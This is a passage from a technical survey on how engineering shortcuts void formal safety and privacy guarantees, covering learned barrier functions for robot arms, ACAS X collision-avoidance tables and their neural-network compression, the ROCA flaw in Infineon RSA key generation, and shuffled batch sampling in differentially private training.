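The safe abort begins when no plan ends in the learned set any more. The controller continues with the last plan that did, while a second processor computes a path from the end of that plan to a standstill. When the arm reaches the end of the old plan, it follows the new path and stops.

Lunardi and colleagues prove that the hard-constraint version of this controller never breaks a limit. The learned set no longer has to be invariant, but they assume that it lies inside the true one, that the engineers know an upper bound on the time needed to stop, and that a second processor is available and finds the stopping path before the old plan runs out.

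That controller still failed in 22 runs with a 2% margin and 9 with a 10% margin, so at least one assumption was false. The learned set most likely extended beyond the true one, which would leave the arm in some states from which it could not stop. The effect of the larger margin supports this, since it turned 13 failures into safe stops and left the number of completed runs at 70. But nobody had shown that 10% was enough, and the remaining 9 failures suggest that it was not. Computing time did not cause the failures, since the slowest stopping path took 0.10 s to compute and about 0.17 s was available.

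The receding version relaxes the requirements further. It constrains a planned state that is known to be able to reach the learned set, rather than always constraining the last one, and this constraint moves one step closer each time the controller plans. Whenever a later planned state falls inside the set, the constraint moves to that state. Lunardi and colleagues prove recursive feasibility if, from every state in the set, the system can either stay in the set or return to it within N steps. This condition is weaker than invariance, so a learned set is more likely to satisfy it. But computing a set guaranteed to satisfy it is as hard as computing an invariant one, so they added the abort here too.

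This version had by far the fewest failures, but its guarantee is void as well. When it aborts, it has one 5 ms step to find the stopping path, but the computation took up to 80 ms. The counts in the table therefore depend on stopping paths that would have arrived too late on a real arm. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest preparing the path in advance, but they did not test this. They also assume that the model of the arm is exact.

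### Checking a learned set

The most direct repair is to prove that the learned set is invariant. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this for barrier functions after training. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each piece, it computes linear bounds on the network, its slope and the equations of motion, and combines them into bounds on the barrier condition. If the condition holds even in the worst case the bounds allow, the piece passes. If it fails even in the best case, the barrier is wrong. Otherwise, the method splits the piece in two and checks each half.

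The method verified all six test cases, which had two to four state variables. The quickest took 1.66 s, and the slowest took 2,147 s and used more than three million pieces. An older solver needed 635 s and 1,820 s for two cases and ran out of time on two others. Vertovec and colleagues used an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card, so better hardware would probably let the method handle somewhat harder cases.

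The number of state variables makes verification harder than the size of the network does. Lunardi and colleagues' arm has six state variables, three positions and three speeds. Zhang and colleagues verified a barrier for a spacecraft model that also has six, taking the sharp edges into account, but their largest network for it took 13,906 s, nearly four hours. They verified a system with eight variables in 35 s, but with a network of only 16 neurons. They conclude that the number of state variables affects computation time most.

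Strong and colleagues avoid the separate check by building the proof into the learning. They sample how the system moves in one step from many states, join the sampled states into triangles, and fit a barrier that is flat on each triangle. The barrier condition becomes a hard constraint at every corner, with an extra margin of

b × L × c,

where b bounds the slope of the barrier, L bounds how much the system's next state can change when its current state changes, and c is the size of the triangle. The margin covers whatever might happen between the samples. Their theorem then guarantees that the whole set is invariant, with no probability attached.

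The method needs a large amount of data even for small systems. All the examples had two state variables, with between 441 and 10,201 sampled states, and each round of the optimisation took between 1 and 110 s. The largest sample was a 101 by 101 grid, and the same spacing in six dimensions would require about a trillion points, though the method can reduce this number by sampling densely only where necessary. The margin also excludes any set in which a state on the edge moves to another state on the edge, so the method finds only sets in which every state on the edge moves inside.

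The guarantee also requires a valid L, and an estimate that is too low voids it, as it does for LoSBO. Strong and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because there are many ways to estimate L from data.

### Ignoring actuator limits

The last shortcut concerns which inputs count as "permitted" in the barrier condition. It is easier to design a barrier as if the motors or brakes could deliver any force, and then reduce, or clip, any command that exceeds their real range. But the clipped input may not satisfy the barrier condition, as the proof requires.

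In the small system, take the upper limit x ≤ 2, the barrier B = 2 − x and α(B) = B. The condition then becomes u ≤ 2 − 2x. The violation can't be prevented once x exceeds 1, but the commands don't look unusual before x = 1.5. At x = 1.2, the condition still allows any u ≤ −0.4. It first requires a full push of −1 at x = 1.5. At x = 1.8 it requires −1.6, but the actuator delivers only −1, and x continues to rise.

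Agrawal and Panagou show the same failure in a simulated cruise control that must stay at least 1.8 seconds' travel behind the car in front. The brakes can slow the car by at most a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A controller that ignored this limit in its design began to brake at 5.0 s, reached the limit at 5.9 s and then came too close. Their own controller, which accounts for the limit, began to brake at 2.9 s and kept a safe distance throughout.

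Their method removes states from the safe region until a real actuator can keep the system in what remains. It first keeps only the states at which even the worst permitted input would satisfy the barrier condition. For the small system, with α(B) = kB, these are the states where

−x − 1 + k(2 − x) ≥ 0.

With k = 1 this gives x ≤ 0.5, which is safe but stricter than necessary. With k = 2 it gives x ≤ 1, the largest invariant set for the upper limit. With k = 3 it gives x ≤ 1.25, which is not invariant. Because the engineer chooses k, the method needs a final check that some permitted input can keep the system in the smaller set. If the check fails, the engineer can choose a different k or remove more states in the same way.

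For the cruise control, Agrawal and Panagou carried out this check by searching for the state with the smallest safety margin. The smallest margin they found was 2.33, and the check requires at least zero. But the problem can have several local minima, and the standard optimisation software they used may stop at one that is not the lowest. The result is good evidence that the set is invariant, but it is a proof only if the search found the true minimum. Since the model has only two state variables, a region-by-region check like that of Vertovec and colleagues could probably settle whether the set is invariant.

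## Precomputed tables and fast prime generation

A controller may have only a fraction of a second to decide, so engineers often do the slow calculation in advance and store the answers for the controller to look up. This preserves a guarantee if someone proves that, for every input, the stored answer equals the computed one or is at least as cautious.

Suppose the braking car's computer stores the safe gap for only two speeds, 35.3 m for 20 m/s and 78 m for 30 m/s. At 25 m/s the formula requires 54.6 m. A lookup that rounds the speed down returns 35.3 m, which is 19 m too short. Linear interpolation returns the midpoint of the two entries, 56.7 m, which is safe. It is also safe at every other speed between the two entries, because the required gap curves upwards with speed and a straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it. With interpolation, the guarantee therefore depends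 on this property of the curve, which needs its own proof.

### A proved region for collision advice

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes close, the main version advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities. They computed a score for every piece of advice in many sample states, with a heavy penalty for near collisions (aircraft within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically) and a light one for disturbing the pilot. In flight, the system interpolates between the stored scores and issues the advice with the highest score.

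The scores are the best on average for the model, which does not prove that any particular piece of advice is safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team to find out where it is. The table was too large to verify directly, so they proved a theorem about advice in general and then compared the table with it. For each piece of advice they defined a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice prevents a near collision. The theorem assumes that:

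- the system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly;
- the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn;
- the pilot begins to comply within 5 s and accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more (3 s and a third of gravity for advice that strengthens earlier advice);
- the pilot keeps following the advice until new advice arrives.

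As an example, take two aircraft flying level at the same height, head-on, and closing at 800 ft/s. The system advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. A pilot who responds at once with the minimum acceleration, 8.05 ft/s², takes 3.1 s to reach that rate and gains 39 ft meanwhile. The other 61 ft take about 2.45 s. The aircraft must still be 500 ft apart when those 5.55 s are over, so the advice is safe if their distance exceeds 500 + 800 × 5.55, or about 4,940 ft. In general, for closing speed c, climb rate v and acceleration a, the distance must exceed

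500 + (c/v)(100 + v²/(2a)).

A pilot who climbs harder ends up higher, so the condition covers every way of complying. If the pilot flies level for 5 s before responding, the aircraft need another 4,000 ft. The proved region is even stricter because it accounts for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way during the delay.

Jeannin and colleagues wrote each region as two formulas. The first refers to every future moment, which makes the proof easier, and the second needs only arithmetic on the current state, which a computer can check quickly. They proved the two equivalent, so replacing the first with the second kept the guarantee. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a paper on replacing parts of verified models, finds that safety with the second formula follows easily from the original theorem.

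### Where the table left the region

The team then checked the advice at all 648,591,384,375 stored combinations in run 13, a development version of the table. With a pilot delay of 3 s, about 15 billion (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the stored advice was outside its safe region although some other advice was inside. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because they include states in which no available advice met the conditions.

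In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 180 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the pilot is climbing at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass with about 1,000 ft of height between them. The table's advice is "do not climb", and a pilot who immediately levels off comes within 67 ft of the intruder's height about 20 s later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve.

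Most counterexamples were less alarming. The first theorem required every piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X often waits before disturbing a pilot and corrects its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the theorem to advice that later advice can still correct. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not all of these are dangerous, because advice can sometimes be safe without meeting the theorem's conditions. Some do appear to be real faults, and the ACAS X team had independently found one case much like the "do not climb" example by simulation.

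### Advice between the stored points

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a stored point, so the system interpolates between neighbouring points, which can produce advice that is not the best at any of them. Suppose that at one point "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "no action" 6, while at the next point "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "no action" 6. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the system advises no action. Checking only the two stored points would miss this advice. Unlike in the car example, nobody had proved anything about the scores that would make interpolation safe. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, "but not a verification".

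The safe-region formula works for any state, stored or not, so an aircraft could evaluate it in flight and replace any advice that fails the check. Jeannin and colleagues discussed this check with the developers, along with two ways of building the regions into the scores. The check would cover the states between grid points, but it would not help where no advice is provably safe, and the guarantee would still depend on the assumptions about pilots and intruders.

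*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxed one of those assumptions by proving safe regions for intruders that turn or change their vertical speed within fixed limits. Some limit is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. Proofs like these used to take a lot of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the work on the original ACAS X proof at hundreds of hours, and presents a method that derives the arithmetic formula automatically.

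### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, also advises horizontal turns. Its horizontal table exceeds 2 GB even after the designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table of an early prototype. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) gives their total size as 2.4 MB. Nobody proved that the networks reproduce every entry, so a theorem about the table would not carry over to them.

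*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a solver that proves statements about a network and applied it to these prototypes. It checked ten properties, for example that the network advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Rounding errors aside, such a proof covers every input in the stated range. But the property concerns only one output of one network. The turn might come too late or go the wrong way, and one second later another of the 45 networks might reverse it.

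Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead studied whole encounters, an approach control engineers call closed-loop analysis. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. Their method works backwards from a collision.

1. Divide all collision states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
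2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks there, and keep the states where the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every search runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If one reaches the starting distance, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

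Bak and Tran usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind and the slower aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the networks turn it back into that path. Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They proved the rounded system safe for that range in about 32 minutes. The proof's scope is narrow, because the networks were meant to work from 100 ft/s upwards and 1,000 ft/s (about 1,100 km/h) is faster than airliners fly. The original networks failed in one encounter at 964 ft/s, just below the proven range.

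The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs. This extra approximation makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee covers the system that flies only if the engineers build the rounding into it.

Random simulation would have revealed much less. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when their heights were converging, or roughly one collision in 21 million encounters. Developers commonly judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

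Bak and Tran's results are for networks that imitate an early prototype. They do not establish whether the prototype's own table fails in the same encounters, so compression may not have caused all of the collisions.

### Networks with a list of exceptions

One way to restore the link to the table is to store the network's mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) runs a network at every grid point and lists the points where its answer is wrong. In flight, the system consults the list first and uses the network only if the state is not on it. The combination matches the full table at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, but a less accurate network needs a longer list. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more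 than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

This guarantee covers only agreement with the table, so any unsafe advice in the table survives. It also holds only at the grid points. An earlier version of the method used verification tools to check all the states in each box between grid values, but only for aircraft at the same height and one fixed pair of speeds. Both tables in the 2026 study are open-source proofs of concept, and the full ACAS X state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger.

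Other recent work extends tools for single networks to the closed loop, where a network steers a system. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a method that analyses the network and the system together and splits difficult cases into smaller ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using an existing network verifier to certify that such combined systems are safe and stable.

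### Primes with a fixed structure

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. RSA's security therefore depends on the assumption that finding the primes from their product takes impractically long, which cryptographers believe is true for large enough keys. It also assumes that the primes are unpredictable, so that nobody can narrow down the search.

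The usual way to find a prime is to draw a random number, test whether it is prime, and try again if it is not. This is slow on a smartcard. Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, supplied a software library that instead built candidates with a fixed structure, most likely to save time. The results were real primes, but they came from a small fraction of the primes of that length. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that for common key lengths an attacker could recover the private key from the public key alone. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the paper's title. *Public disclosure*, the announcement by the discoverers' laboratory, CRoCS, estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost no more than about $40,000 in rented computing time at 2017 prices.

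Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* describes speeding up the prime search as common practice, which is a fair defence of the general idea. Nemec and colleagues point to a similar published method for smartcards, by Joye and Paillier, that does not have the flaw. It always draws a random value at a step where Infineon's library used a constant. Because of that constant, the assumption that the primes were unpredictable was false, even though the chip's random number generator worked properly.

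Nemec and colleagues looked for keys with the structure wherever they could obtain samples:

| Source | Sample | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian ID cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 keys (55%) |
| Estonian e-resident cards | 4,414 e-residents | 4,414 keys (100%) |
| Estonian mobile ID | 30,471 citizens | none |
| Laptops with a security chip | 41 laptops | 10 laptops (24%) |
| PGP keys for email | 9 million keys | 2,892 keys |
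| GitHub developers' login keys | 4.7 million keys | 447 keys |
| Web server certificates | over 100 million | 15 keys |
| Payment cards | 13 cards | none |

Only some affected keys could be broken in practice, because the difficulty depended on key length. Of the 2,892 PGP keys, 956 had a length that made recovery practical. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices contained the flaw. Estonia blocked the certificates of 760,000 ID cards, according to SC Magazine, and IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports that Spanish police deactivated the certificates of electronic IDs produced since April 2015.

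Many of these products had security certificates. Devices with the library had passed FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, at level EAL 5+. Infineon's laptop security chips were certified at the lower level EAL4, which Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* calls moderate. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled files, without source code, even for certification. The FIPS rules that Nemec and colleagues mention require the numbers just below and above each prime to have a large factor. These rules apply to each prime individually, so a prime can satisfy them and still come from a pool that is too small.

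### Who could have noticed

The checks in these cases covered individual items, but the guarantees covered more than those items. The advice at a stored point can be safe while the advice halfway to the next point is unsafe. Each network can give a reasonable answer in an encounter that still ends in a collision. Testing whether a number is prime cannot show how many other numbers the chip might have chosen.

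The larger checks needed very different resources. For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues needed the development team's tables, a proof and, for the 2016 comparison, about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. Bak and Tran used a well-known set of benchmark networks and one rented server. The researchers who discovered ROCA noticed unusual statistics in a large number of keys they had generated on smartcards and exported, without having the source code or the compiled library. Infineon or an evaluator could have run the same kind of test before the chips went on sale, but the flaw was in certified devices by 2012 and was discovered only in January 2017.

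By then the library's flaw was hard to repair. The ACAS X developers could correct a table that was still in development, and vendors could update some laptop chips, but many smartcards hold the library in read-only memory. Their owners could keep using RSA safely only by generating keys elsewhere and importing them, which works because the flaw affected only key generation.

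## Batch sampling in differentially private training

Infineon's key generation failed because it used a constant in place of a random value. Differentially private training also depends on a random choice of which training records go into each batch. Engineers often replace the random procedure in the proof with a faster one that is still random, but not in the way the proof requires.

A trained model can reveal its training data. For example, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular patient's record was used. Differential privacy is a proven limit on how much one person's record can change an algorithm's output.

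### What ε and δ limit

Take two data sets that differ only in one person's record, and any outcome an attacker might look for, such as a model that is unusually confident about that person. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every outcome,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two data sets swapped. The term δ is a small allowance, often around one in a million, for outcomes that exceed the ratio.

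With ε = 1 the ratio is 2.7, so, leaving δ aside, an outcome that has a 1% probability without the record can have at most 2.7% with it. With ε = 11 the ratio is about 60,000, so an outcome with a probability of 1 in 60,000 without the record could be certain with it. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the record was in the data can become at most 73% sure if ε = 1, but 99.998% sure if ε = 11.

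Smaller values of ε require more noise, which makes models less accurate. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results on a standard image benchmark where the best accuracy was 60% at ε ≈ 1, and exceeding 80% required ε ≈ 8. They call the worst-case meaning of ε = 8 "dubious", since e⁸ is about 3,000.

### One step of DP-SGD

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that record. It then changes the parameters accordingly. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues introduced a private version, DP-SGD, in which each step has four parts.

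1. Draw a batch of about b records from the n in the data set.
2. Calculate each record's gradient g and clip it to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by C/‖g‖ if it is longer than C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. (Computers can only approximate this noise, which causes separate problems.)
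4. Divide by b and update the parameters.

A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε from σ, the sampling rate b/n, the number of steps T and the chosen δ. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) points out that the ε that comes with a model is computed, not measured. The accountant receives only these four numbers, so it returns the same ε however the software drew the batches.

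Clipping ensures that one person's record can change the sum by at most C. If σ = 0.5, the noise is typically half that size, so it hides little when the attacker knows the record is in the batch. At this noise level, most of the guarantee comes from the attacker's uncertainty about which batches contain the record.

### Where the proof uses independence

The standard proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch with probability q = b/n, independently of other records and batches. The proof allows for an attacker who knows every record except one person's and can subtract the known records' contributions. With C = 1, this leaves noise centred on 0 if the person's record is not in the data. If it is, the noise is centred on 1 with probability q and on 0 otherwise. With q = 1/10,000, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart in a single step, and the accountant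 combines the small privacy losses from all T steps.

The subtraction is harmless only if the other records in a batch are independent of whether the person's record is there too. Batches must also be independent of each other for the accountant to treat the steps separately.

Shuffling breaks both assumptions. The software puts all the records in random order, cuts the list into batches of exactly b records, and usually repeats this for each pass through the data (an epoch). A record in the first batch cannot be in the second, and it takes a place that another record would have had.

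### Why engineers shuffle

Poisson sampling needs access to records scattered throughout the data set, which is slow if the data do not fit in memory. It also produces batches of different sizes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that a change of batch size can force the JAX framework to recompile the training program, and that Google's TPU chips require fixed sizes. Engineers often save memory by adding up the gradients of several small batches to imitate a large one, but this fails with Poisson sampling because, as the Opacus library's *intro to advanced features* explains, two small Poisson batches do not make one large Poisson batch.

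Abadi and colleagues disclosed the substitution, writing that in practice one shuffles the records for efficiency, but that they assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis". Later authors kept the calculation but did not always disclose the shuffling. In 2022, De and colleagues trained image classifiers and said that they had shuffled, but reported ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Li and colleagues, who trained language models the same year, did not mention shuffling. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues found it by reading the code, and reported it in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024). In a 2023 survey, Ponomareva and colleagues called the practice of shuffling but reporting ε for Poisson sampling "common, though inaccurate".

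### How the other records reveal the batch

For years nobody knew whether the substitution made much difference. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can, using a very simple data set in which the person's record contributes +1 and every other record contributes −1. In the alternative data set, a blank record that contributes 0 replaces the person's, which keeps the number of records the same.

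Suppose each batch holds 100 records. A batch without the person's record sums to −100. The batch with it holds only 99 others, so it sums to −98, or to −99 if the record is blank. The attacker adds 100 to every noisy sum and looks at the largest result. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 batches, Chua and colleagues' formula gives a 16% chance that this result exceeds 2.5 if the person's record is there, but only 0.4% if it is blank. For these settings the Poisson calculation gives an ε below 1.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which would cap the first probability at about 3%, so this guarantee does not hold for shuffled batches.

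With Poisson sampling, the person's record does not displace another one, so the other records say nothing about where it is.

Chua and colleagues also calculated how large ε must be for one epoch of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶. At σ = 0.5, it is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. If the software goes through the records in a fixed order that the attacker knows, ε is about 11.00. So in the worst case, shuffling provides almost none of the protection that the accountant's calculation includes for random batches. More noise reduces ε for both methods but does not close the gap. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

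For a large enough ε, shuffling requires a smaller δ than Poisson sampling. This does not justify the usual reports, because shuffling requires a larger δ at many of the ε values that people quote.

The quoted guarantee is void, and the calculation shows that its number is also wrong for at least some data. However, Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, so an engineer who shuffles can still report the weaker fixed-order guarantee, which in this example is 11.00 instead of 1.96.

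### Measuring the leak

The example above uses artificial data and a mechanism that adds up numbers without training anything. Annamalai and colleagues tested whether training real networks leaks more than claimed, using a privacy audit. An audit is a game that the researchers repeat many times:

1. The attacker chooses a target record.
2. The researchers train a model on data that contain either the target or a blank record.
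3. The attacker examines the noisy updates from each step and guesses which it was.
4. From the rates of false alarms and misses, the researchers calculate the smallest ε that is compatible with the attacker's success.

For instance, if the attacker correctly reports the target in 3.2% of the runs that contain it and wrongly reports it in 0.1% of the others, the ratio is 32 and ε must be at least ln 32, or about 3.5. Annamalai and colleagues estimated both error rates cautiously, so each measured ε is a lower bound with 95% confidence. To make the best guess, their attacker calculates how likely the observed updates are with the target and with the blank record, accounting for every batch that might have held it.

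Annamalai and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures of clothing. They added enough noise for ε = 1.0 under Poisson sampling, but shuffled the data instead. With batches of 100, the audit measured an ε of 3.46 over a million observations. With batches of 1,000, it measured 0.96. The second result does not show that ε = 1.0 holds for larger batches, because an audit finds only what its attacker can detect. They think the other records' gradients obscured the signal, and that about a billion observations might reveal larger leaks.

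They also audited 101 combinations of noise, steps and epochs from the work of De and Li and their colleagues and found substantial gaps in two-thirds of them. The table gives the largest gap for each data set.

| Data set | Noise σ | Claimed ε | Measured ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 | 1.02 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 | 1.80 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 | 3.27 |
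| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 | 3.53 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 | 3.70 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 | 4.25 |

The gaps are largest where the noise is smallest, as the calculations by Chua and colleagues suggest. These figures come from a simplified mechanism that uses the published settings and assumes an attacker who controls every gradient. They show that the settings do not guarantee the claimed ε, but not that anyone could extract that much information from the published models.

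### Two faulty kinds of shuffling

Some software does not shuffle properly. Partial shuffling mixes records only within a limited buffer, so a record near the start of the file always ends up in an early batch. Batch-then-shuffle cuts the file into batches and then shuffles their order. A record therefore always shares a batch with its neighbours in the file, and an attacker who can recognise the neighbours can find the record's batch.

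Annamalai and colleagues audited both at a claimed ε of 0.1. They measured 0.09 for correct shuffling, 0.29 for partial shuffling with a buffer of 1,000 records, and 1.00 for batch-then-shuffle. On GitHub they found about 290 files that batch before shuffling and 10,800 that use the correct order. The search covered code for ordinary training, where the mistake doesn't affect privacy, but engineers often build private training on top of such code.

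### How much the gap matters

Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and strong attackers. They compared three attackers on batches of 100. The weakest could insert only the target's gradient, and its measured ε never exceeded the claimed value. The second could also insert one gradient into each of the other batches, and it produced the measured ε of 3.46 above. The strongest controlled every gradient and reached 4.06, also against a claimed ε of 1.0.

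Real attackers usually have even less access. Modi and colleagues note that a company can compute its own gradients and publish only the final model, which rules out the second and third attackers. This is a reasonable argument that shuffled training often protects people well in practice, but it does not justify the reported ε, because a differential privacy guarantee must hold whatever the other records are and however much the attacker knows about them. A company that wants to rely on attackers being weaker needs a theorem that covers them, or it should present its audit results as test results.

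The mistake is also hard for a project's own engineers to notice. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's library for private training, warns that a flawed privacy mechanism often works "too well". The model trains smoothly and its accuracy may even improve, so nothing prompts the engineers to look for an error.

### Making Poisson sampling practical

The most direct repair is to run the algorithm that the proof describes. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues made this possible for very large data sets with truncated Poisson sampling. They draw the batches in advance, in parallel on many computers. They pad batches below a fixed maximum size with dummy records that have no effect on training, and drop the excess records from larger ones.

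Dropping records also departs from Poisson sampling, so Chua and colleagues modified the proof to account for it. The effect on the privacy guarantee is small if the maximum batch size is well above the average. With 1,000 records expected and room for 1,250, fewer than one batch in a trillion would overflow, though about a fifth of each batch would be padding.

Chua and colleagues found that shuffled and Poisson batches produced similarly accurate models with the same noise. They then compared models at the same ε, favoring shuffling by assuming the lowest ε it could have. Shuffling did worse when ε was small, because it needed more noise. Shuffling therefore saves engineering work but has no clear advantage in accuracy once the accounting is correct.

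Google has since used truncated Poisson sampling to train a language model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports doing the sampling inside the data-loading program, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is weaker for information that appears in many sequences.

### Accounting for shuffling directly

Another repair would be to keep shuffling and calculate its true ε, but nobody has a tight method for this yet. Chua and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that their data set of +1 and −1 is the worst case for shuffling. If so, a privacy accountant would need to consider only that case. The audits support the conjecture, since their estimates never exceeded the calculated lower bound and matched it with enough observations.

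But the conjecture remains unproved. Van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, show why one easy way to prove it fails. They prove that the simpler worst case, which is valid when records are assigned to batches independently, underestimates the leak from fixed-size shuffling for any number of batches.

Better accounting could not make very low noise safe. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that one shuffled epoch of M steps needs a noise multiplier σ of at least 1/√(2 ln M) for meaningful worst-case privacy. For 10,000 steps, this minimum is 0.23. Below it, the bound implies that a worst-case attacker who starts with even odds can guess whether a record was in the training data correctly about 73% of the time. A similar limit applies to Poisson sampling,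 so switching to it does not avoid the problem.

### Letting each record choose its batch

A third repair uses a sampling method that is nearly as convenient as shuffling but easier to analyse. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing each record in one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the other records. Every record appears exactly once per epoch, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes vary. The person's record no longer takes another record's place, so the positions of the other records cannot reveal which batch it is in.

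The new method needs its own privacy accounting, because a record that appears in one batch still cannot appear in any other. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (2025), in which Chua and colleagues combine three of their papers, estimates ε by repeated random simulation. In their experiments, the new method produced models about as accurate as shuffling did at the same noise level, with privacy similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

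This still does not justify quoting the Poisson figure. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* studies random allocation, a more general method in which each record enters a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, and identifies the privacy levels at which it is at least as private as Poisson sampling and those at which it is not. Van Dijk and Ertan provide a formula for the case of one batch per epoch, but it is very conservative. Under it, with σ = 1, limiting an attacker's success to 50.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing, requires about 1.14 million steps and 11.4 million records. A numerical accountant is more useful for most purposes, and *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) lists one for Balls-and-Bins as well as for Poisson sampling.

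### What the libraries do in 2026

The main libraries now differ mostly in how much they leave to the user. Opacus, a library for PyTorch, replaces the user's data loader with one that performs Poisson sampling unless the user turns this off. *Privacy Engine*, part of the Opacus documentation, says that turning it off "technically" does not fit the assumptions of the accounting, but can be "a good approximation" when Poisson sampling is not feasible. The results above show that the approximation can be poor, and the documentation describes no separate way to calculate ε when Poisson sampling is off.

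McKenna and colleagues write that replacing Poisson sampling with shuffling "invalidates the privacy guarantee". JAX-Privacy includes several correct sampling methods, tools for padding batches, and accounting for truncated Poisson sampling, but the user still chooses which sampler to use. TensorFlow Privacy, an older Google library, has a function that calculates ε and includes a reminder that the figure assumes Poisson sampling.

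Despite these options, most practical implementations still shuffle and report ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, according to Ertan and van Dijk (2026). A reader cannot tell from a published model's ε alone which sampler produced the batches without the training code or an explicit statement.

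## Statistical certificates that use the same samples twice

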